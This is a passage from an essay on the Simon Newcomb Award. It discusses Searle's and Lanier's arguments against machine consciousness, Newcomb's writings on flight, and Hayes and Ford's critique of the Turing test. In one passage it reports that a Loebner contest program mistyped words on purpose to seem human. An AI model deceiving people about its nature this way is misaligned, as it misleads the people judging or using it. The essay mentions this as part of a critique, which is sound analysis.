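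Bishop's puzzle is harder to dismiss than the wall argument, because it is odd that what a machine would have done, but didn't, should affect what it feels now. But the puzzle is about consciousness and doesn't support the claim that software exists only for observers. Anyone who uses a word processor cares what it would do if they pressed a different key.

Hayes and Ford dismissed Searle's wall argument in a short passage. They took him to be saying that software doesn't exist and that the whole vocabulary of computer science is therefore meaningless. They agreed that a programmed computer is, in a sense, merely hardware "arranged in a suitable way", but they didn't find that sense very interesting. They thought Searle had exaggerated a small insight into a proof of impossibility.

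The remark about suitable arrangement points towards the right answer, since nobody has arranged the wall to respond to a keyboard. But Hayes and Ford didn't say which arrangements are suitable, and Searle had complained in 1990 that people who worked on computation couldn't agree on that. Chalmers needed a long paper to give an answer, and he left gaps. Hayes and Ford were also a little unfair about meaninglessness, because sentences about bank balances mean something even though money depends on what people treat as money. But Searle invited their reading by writing that a program has "no real existence" beyond the medium that implements it.

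### Lanier's rainstorm

Hayes and Ford gave Lanier the prize in the issue of AI Magazine dated 15 December 1998. Lanier, in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, takes a familiar story in favour of conscious machines and keeps going until it becomes absurd:

1. Replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. You would presumably stay conscious. Now use simulated neurons instead, connected by radio to the real ones still in your head, until your whole brain is software.
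2. Software is a list of numbers. Measure the position of every raindrop in a storm, and you have another list of numbers.
3. Search through all possible computers, up to some enormous size, until you find one that reads the raindrop list as a program equivalent to your brain.
4. Perhaps you object that the rain is only code and isn't computing anything. Then measure a larger storm, and find a computer that reads it as your brain *and* as the computer from stage 3.
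5. Perhaps you object that nobody has switched this second computer on. Then measure how the drops move, and find a computer that reads their movements as your brain changing over time.
6. Perhaps you object that the drops don't influence one another. Then use a swarm of asteroids, which pull on each other by gravity.

By this point, Lanier says, your brain is running everywhere, even "in the dimples of gummy bears".

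The argument goes wrong at stage 3, as a small example shows. Suppose 10110 stands for your brain and 01100 for the rain. Flipping each digit of the rain wherever the key 11010 has a 1 gives 10110, your brain. But a different key would turn the same rain into any other five-digit binary number, so the brain came from the key. In the same way, the computer in stage 3 supplies the brain, and the rain contributes practically nothing.

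In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, Lanier uses a meteor shower as his example. He concedes in a note that you could get any program out of any large enough set of data by building a computer with a big lookup table that pairs the data you have with the program you want. He says this "feels like cheating" and proposes searching instead for a computer with no advance knowledge of your brain built in, a search he compares to cracking a very large code.

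Searching is still cheating, because the searcher has to check each candidate against your brain to know when to stop. Any computer that passes must contain, in some form, the information about your brain that the meteors lack, which is nearly all of it.

Chalmers's answer to Searle's wall argument also answers the later stages of Lanier's thought experiment. The drops' movements record only one run. Asteroids do influence each other, but if you push one, the others won't respond as your neurons would. Lanier considered a related objection, that a real computer can run without advance knowledge of what it will do, whereas his computers require it. He thought this credited deterministic machines with "a mystical kind of free will". But a machine doesn't need free will to respond differently under different conditions. A thermostat would have turned the heating off if the day had been warmer.

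He had a better puzzle in the same essay. Suppose that a computer has simulated you and your friends and saved everything on a disk. If you then take the disk out, are you still having those experiences? If not, why would running the program again bring them back, when it adds no information to the disk? Anyone who thinks that minds are programs has to explain what running the program adds. Chalmers's view suggests an answer, since he held that a videotape of his life would go through the right sequence of states without being a mind. Unlike a recording, a running program could have gone differently. Bishop's puzzle was also about whether that difference is enough for experience.

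In another note, Lanier said he was "both bolstered and disappointed" to learn that Searle had also argued that computation isn't intrinsic to nature. He had wanted to publish the idea first. He thought Searle left room for some kind of computer to exist objectively in the right context. Lanier went further. He wrote that a Martian would see no difference in kind between a rock, a toaster and a Macintosh, because physics can explain everything the Macintosh does without mentioning computers. He argued that an instrument for detecting computers would be useless because it would find them everywhere.

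Such an instrument could test for Chalmers's conditions, and a rock would fail that test for any complicated program. Lanier considered a different test, which looks for the machine that best fits the behaviour of some piece of the universe. He objected that someone would first have to choose the piece, and that the search for the best fit would never end. Those are real difficulties for a Martian engineer, but they don't show that there is nothing to detect.

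Lanier wrote that he did not know for certain where consciousness is, and he did not claim to have proved that computers can't be conscious. For him, the meaningful result was how much AI's defenders disagreed about the stage at which he had gone too far. The argument does better when judged by that aim, because in 1996 even Chalmers, a careful defender, still regarded a complete rule for telling real implementations from fake ones as an open problem.

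Still, disagreement about where an argument fails is weak evidence that it succeeds. Philosophers have long disagreed, for example, about what is wrong with Zeno's proof that Achilles can never catch a tortoise. Lanier also said that rules strict enough to exclude his examples also exclude the brain. That is true of the rule he mentioned, that a conscious thing must be the *smallest* physical system matching a conscious algorithm, but Chalmers's rule excludes the storm without excluding the brain.

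In the second half of *Mindless Thought Experiments*, Lanier worried that people make themselves stupid so that software will seem smart. For example, they change their habits to improve the credit ratings that programs calculate for them. He also objected that when an algorithm refuses someone a loan, no particular person has to answer for it. And if users believe that a program is intelligent, they adapt to it instead of complaining, so its designers learn less about its faults.

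Lanier's complaint about credit ratings does not depend on his raindrop argument, so it could be right even if that argument is wrong. The award's rules excluded complaints of this kind.

### Language models and capable behaviour

A language model resembles the Chinese room more closely than any program Searle could have seen in 1980. It takes in symbols, does arithmetic on them and produces fluent Chinese. Its rules come from training instead of a rule book, but this makes little difference to Searle's argument, since a patient enough person could do the arithmetic by hand without learning any Chinese.

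*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) discusses Searle's Chinese room and stresses that the argument concerns genuine understanding, the inner side of cognition. The paper links it to the problem of how anyone can tell whether another being has a mind. The quality of a chatbot's answers therefore neither refutes nor supports Searle, because the room in his story already answers perfectly. People sometimes cite the Chinese room as if it predicted bad answers.

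When critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, Searle replied that a camera only delivers more symbols to the man in the room. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and find the same point in a 2026 argument by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light and heat into numbers, its program works only on the numbers, and its motors turn numbers back into movement. But the eye also turns light into nerve signals, and the light never reaches the rest of the brain. So anyone who makes this argument has to say what brains have that robots lack. Bishop and Nasuto point to metabolism and the way living things organise themselves. That is a definite proposal, but it needs its own defence, because the Chinese room doesn't show that metabolism produces meaning.

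Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He held that another machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He also said that a computer could obviously simulate the brain's operations, as it can simulate the weather. Lanier saw no barrier to a scientific account of thought and behaviour.

Searle often pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. A simulated accountant, however, can produce a correct tax return. His argument gives a reason to doubt that the program understands tax, but not to expect mistakes in the return.

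## The comparison with flight, and how the award was received

Hayes and Ford took their example of Newcomb's reasoning from "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", an article in the weekly magazine The Independent. They dated it 1901, but it came out on 22 October 1903, according to Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) and Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. Newcomb wrote it just after Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had failed to launch a flying machine. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December, eight weeks after the article appeared. Hayes and Ford may have confused it with "Is the Airship Coming?", which Newcomb published in McClure's Magazine in September 1901.

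Newcomb later combined the two articles into a chapter of his 1906 book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*.

### Weight, lift and stopping

Newcomb's main argument was about size. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, he imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and thick as the other. The larger has 2³ = 8 times the weight but only 2² = 4 times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the smallest machines would fly first, and that the first would be built by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. A newspaper summary called *The Prospects for Flying* shows that he used the same scaling law in the *Independent*.

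The law is correct, but it doesn't rule out large aircraft. Lift depends on speed as well as wing area, and grows roughly with the square of the speed. If each square foot of wing has to carry twice the weight, the machine must fly about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), which requires a better engine but no new physics. A larger machine can also use a different design, as Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out. In 1906 Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said that his law compared only machines built on the same model. The law therefore rules out only making a large aircraft by scaling up a small one, which is a much weaker claim than his argument needed.

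Hayes and Ford most enjoyed Newcomb's argument about stopping. Newcomb imagined a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second, kept up only by his speed, and asked, "How is he ever going to stop?" Hayes and Ford answered, "Very carefully." In practice, the pilot raises the nose as the machine slows, so the wing meets the air at a steeper angle and still produces enough lift until the machine is almost on the ground. Newcomb had thought of this but objected that it would increase the resistance, which helps a pilot who is trying to stop.

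Newcomb also overestimated the speed a flying machine would need. Orville Wright's telegram home, reproduced in *The Achievement of Flight*, gives an average of 31 miles per hour through the air, or about 45 feet per second. The brothers were flying into a 21-mile-per-hour wind, so they crossed the ground at only about 10 miles per hour. Newcomb had pictured a flat wing ten feet square. The Wrights' curved wings had about five times that area and could hold the machine up at a much lower speed. But he had a point about delicate machinery, since the last landing of the day broke the frame that held the elevator.

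Some of the evidence against Newcomb was already available. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made around two thousand glider flights and landed safely from nearly all of them before a crash killed him in 1896. An aeroplane whose engine stops becomes a glider, which is dangerous, but pilots often survive it. Newcomb had also objected that any breakdown would be "necessarily fatal", because a ship with a broken engine floats while an aeroplane with a broken engine falls.

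### Did Newcomb say flight was impossible?

Ford and Hayes wrote in 1996 that Newcomb had "proved" heavier-than-air flight impossible; the quotation marks are theirs. How fair this is depends on which version one reads.

In 1901 Newcomb declined to give a yes or no answer about flight, because people would accuse him of setting limits to invention. He then argued that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force". In 1903 he suggested that flight might be like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible, but added that he did not claim this as "a necessary conclusion from any past experience". He even thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would find natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than a bird.

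The 1906 version is firmer. It drops the disclaimer and changes "quite likely" to "not impossible". Near the end, Newcomb says that no combination of known substances, machines and forces can make a practical machine for flying long distances, and he thinks he has shown this as thoroughly as anyone could show a fact of physics. By then the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, although many people still doubted the reports. In 1911, when Harry Atwood had just flown from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the sentence against Newcomb. According to Today in Science History, a blunter remark often credited to Newcomb, that flight is "utterly impossible", has no known source.

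"Proved impossible" is an unfair description of the articles of 1901 and 1903 but a fairly accurate one of the book, if one adds "with known materials and forces". Even with that condition, Newcomb was wrong, because the Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which existed when he wrote. When he asked whether steel, cloth and wire could make a successful flying machine, he mentioned only steam and electricity as sources of power. He was still unconvinced in 1908, when The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported that he did not share the public's belief in great practical progress.

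Hayes and Ford also accused Newcomb of disdain for practical experiments. This is a little harsh, since he discussed a test in which the inventor Hiram Maxim got a machine to rise from its rails. But he took Maxim's failure to follow it up as a sign that the difficulty was insurmountable, when Maxim might have run out of money or patience. Newcomb also guessed well about two kinds of machine that later flew. He recommended very large airships, and thought that if a heavier-than-air machine could work at all, it might have wings turning around a vertical axis, like a toy that rises when it spins.

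### Newcomb and Searle

Hayes and Ford named the award after Newcomb as a warning about overconfident outsiders, and they thought Searle fitted the pattern best. They listed seven similarities between the two men, some more convincing than others.

| Charge against both men | Newcomb | Searle |
|---|---|---|
| Famous for work in another field | Astronomy | Philosophy of language |
| Clever arguments | His weight law is correct | People still debate the Chinese room |
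| Fails to understand a central idea of the new science | Didn't see how an aeroplane could slow down and land | Arguably overlooked what a program *would* do with other inputs |
| Answers opponents with wit and scorn, ignoring what they say | Joked about hummingbirds, but accepted Bell's point | Gave a direct answer to the systems reply |
| Repeats himself | Reused whole passages from 1901 in 1906 | Published versions in 1980, 1990 and 1992 |
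| Likes thought experiments, avoids technical details | Imagined a flying machine the size of a watch, but discussed Maxim's test | Imagined a room full of Chinese symbols |
| Takes on too much authority with lay readers | Wrote for popular magazines | Wrote for Scientific American |

Most of these charges are about how Newcomb and Searle behaved, and a famous, witty and repetitive writer can still be right. Only the charge that Searle failed to understand a central idea bears on whether his argument works, and that is what he and his critics disagree about. Hayes and Ford gave a reason for thinking that he had failed to understand software, but they wrote more about his likeness to Newcomb than about that reason.

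Ford and Hayes compared the arguments as well as the men. Newcomb was right that landing an aircraft is tricky, but in their view he exaggerated this insight, just as Searle exaggerated his about software. Comparing the arguments is better than comparing the men because readers can check an argument for exaggeration.

### Why build a bird?

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford used flight to make a different argument, about what AI researchers should try to build. They thought Turing's imitation game had misled the field. In the usual version, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, and the machine tries to pass as the person.

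They objected that passing the game proves little, because it shows only that a judge failed to find a difference, and a cleverer judge might have found one. The game also gives no credit for partial progress, and it rewards deception. One winner of the Loebner competition, a yearly contest based on Turing's idea, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human speed. Some of the contest's judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

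Ford and Hayes wrote that adding human weaknesses to a useful machine is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They thought it made sense for early inventors to copy everything about birds, since nobody knew how birds flew and copying was a way to find out which parts mattered. But progress came quickly once people stopped trying to make artificial birds. The Wrights separated the problems of lift, engine power, balance and steering, and solved each by whatever means worked. Experiments with artificial wings led to the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift efficiently. Until then, people couldn't recognise the airfoil in a gull's wing.

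Aircraft have since reached three times the speed of sound, but none can land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. Hayes and Ford concluded that no aircraft would pass a Turing test for flight, and that this doesn't matter. They hoped that computer science would supply principles of thought that apply to both brains and machines, as aerodynamics applies to both feathers and metal. They called this part of the talk "On Computational Wings", and used the same title for a 1998 Scientific American article.

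Maurice Wilkes, whom Ford and Hayes listed among the award's first nominees, had already used the comparison to make the same point. He wrote in 1968 that engineers who drew inspiration from animals had usually gone wrong, and gave flapping-wing aircraft as his example (quoted on AZ Quotes).

If AI need not copy people, it can do things that people can't. In the 1995 talk, Hayes and Ford wanted machines that would amplify human thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscles. In *Cognitive Orthoses* (2015), Ford, Hayes and colleagues compared AI to glasses, which help people see although they would never pass a Turing test for being an eye. They distinguished an orthosis, which corrects or strengthens an ability, from a prosthesis, which replaces a missing one. In either case, how well the device fits its user matters most. They thought older people whose memory or reasoning was declining might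 especially benefit.

### Imitation after all

The Wright brothers did borrow from birds. Wilbur watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers built a machine whose wings twisted too. This shows that copying an animal selectively can be a good method. Ford and colleagues acknowledged that the Wrights were keen birdwatchers, and said the brothers had asked different questions about what they saw.

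The evidence from AI's history since 1995 is also mixed. Language models don't work much like brains, which fits the comparison with flight. But their training begins with predicting text that people wrote, so imitating human behaviour proved a very productive goal. Hayes and Ford had suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers, and had said that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless. Both statements look less plausible now. Their advice on methods has held up better. Some researchers at the time thought that statistical translation wasn't really AI, and Hayes and Ford told them, "If it works, or seems plausible, try it."

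Bernardo Gonçalves, a Brazilian researcher who has written a book on Turing's test, answered their talk in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. He argues that they judged a thought experiment as if it were the design for a practical one, a habit he traces to Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA and the Loebner contest. Turing had been happy to test machines at chess. He turned to conversation after critics, including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, demanded mastery of language. Turing also ruled out machines built specially to pass, so deliberate typing mistakes would count against the contest rather than against him.

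Gonçalves makes a good case about what Turing meant, but Hayes and Ford were also complaining about how AI researchers had used the idea. They quoted a 1993 textbook that defined AI as building a system that could reliably pass the test. A thought experiment can be a poor research goal even if its inventor never intended it as one. But Gonçalves also argues that success at the test taught researchers that a machine can master language by learning from patterns of use, without hand-written rules.

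He also doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between machines that help people and machines that replace them. A nineteenth-century knitting frame helped the worker who operated it and put several others out of work. This is a problem for the comparison with glasses, because one worker's glasses don't let an employer manage without the other workers. A designer may still find the distinction useful.

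### Where the comparison breaks down

The Wrights could refute Newcomb by flying. People disagreed about whether the reports were true, but not about what they would prove if true. No performance could refute Searle in that way, because his Chinese room argument already assumes perfect answers. The comparison works better against critics who say machines will never be able to *do* something.

Hayes and Ford's 1995 talk suggests how they might have replied. They expected the meaning of "cognitive" to change as the science developed, much as physics had changed the meaning of "energy". They also said that Turing's ultimate aim, which they shared, was to remove the difference between thinking people and unthinking machines, not to describe it. This is a sensible attitude for an engineer, but a change in how people use a word can't settle whether a machine has experiences.

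Another weakness is that one bad proof of impossibility tells us little about the next one. Newcomb himself gave examples of good ones, such as the proofs that nobody can square the circle or trisect every angle with a ruler and compass. He also recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky, and he rightly sided with the scientists who called it absurd. Anyone with an unpopular invention can cite his mistake about flight. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website about Johann Bessler's supposed perpetual-motion wheel, includes the story too, although perpetual motion is impossible.

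The award rested on more than Newcomb's story, since the citations for Penrose and Rychlak identified specific errors. Whether those objections are sound doesn't depend on what Newcomb wrote about flying. His story is a reason to check an impossibility proof carefully, but it doesn't show whether the proof is wrong.

Hayes and Ford also chose Newcomb knowing how things had turned out. Anyone who looks can find eminent sceptics who were wrong about aircraft, and others who were right about rainmaking. To learn how far to trust such sceptics, you would have to collect their predictions without knowing the results, then count how many were right. Nobody seems to have done this for the award. Its founders said that inventors' attempts to copy birds "made good sense at the time", but they weren't as generous to Newcomb.

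Newcomb had anticipated an argument like theirs. He wrote in 1901 that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference. He was right, but he then made the opposite mistake of treating a long record of failure as strong evidence that success would never come.

### Flight and the dangers of AI

The award's rules excluded claims that AI would do harm, but Ford and Hayes later used the comparison with flight against those claims too. In their 2015 article, Ford and colleagues complained that critics had gone within about a decade from calling AI impossible to calling it the greatest danger people had ever faced. They saw the same change in the history of flight. By the 1920s, they wrote, nobody doubted that aircraft were possible, but authors wanted an international agreement to ban them as too dangerous, and lobbyists in several capitals pressed for laws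 against flying.

They thought the fear came from the old ambition to build an artificial human. They argued that the dangerous machine in fiction is often "too human" rather than too intelligent. Hayes and Ford had made a similar remark in a footnote to the 1995 talk, tracing worries about superhuman machines to the idea that such machines would have political ambitions and give in to moral temptation.

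This use of the comparison is weaker than the earlier ones. Newcomb was wrong about whether people could fly, but the people who feared aircraft were partly right about the danger. Within a generation, bombers had destroyed whole cities. Civil flying became very safe only after decades of accident investigations, inspections and licensing. Many people who worry about AI today fear that a very capable system will pursue a goal its makers specified badly, which wouldn't require it to have human ambitions. The history of flight can't show that this worry is mistaken, and if anything it suggests that a technology can both succeed and be dangerous.

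### Reception

There is little evidence of how people received the award. Bringsjord's reply in *AI Magazine* is the only known response from a winner. There is no sign of a published debate about whether the prize was fair, or of courses that used it to teach the arguments.

Later discussion has centred on the talk about the Turing test. Gonçalves examines that talk closely but doesn't mention the award. Ford and colleagues don't mention it in 2015 either, although they bring up the scientists who said the Wrights would fail. They identify one only as the president of the National Academy of Sciences. If they meant Newcomb, the title is wrong, because he never held that post.
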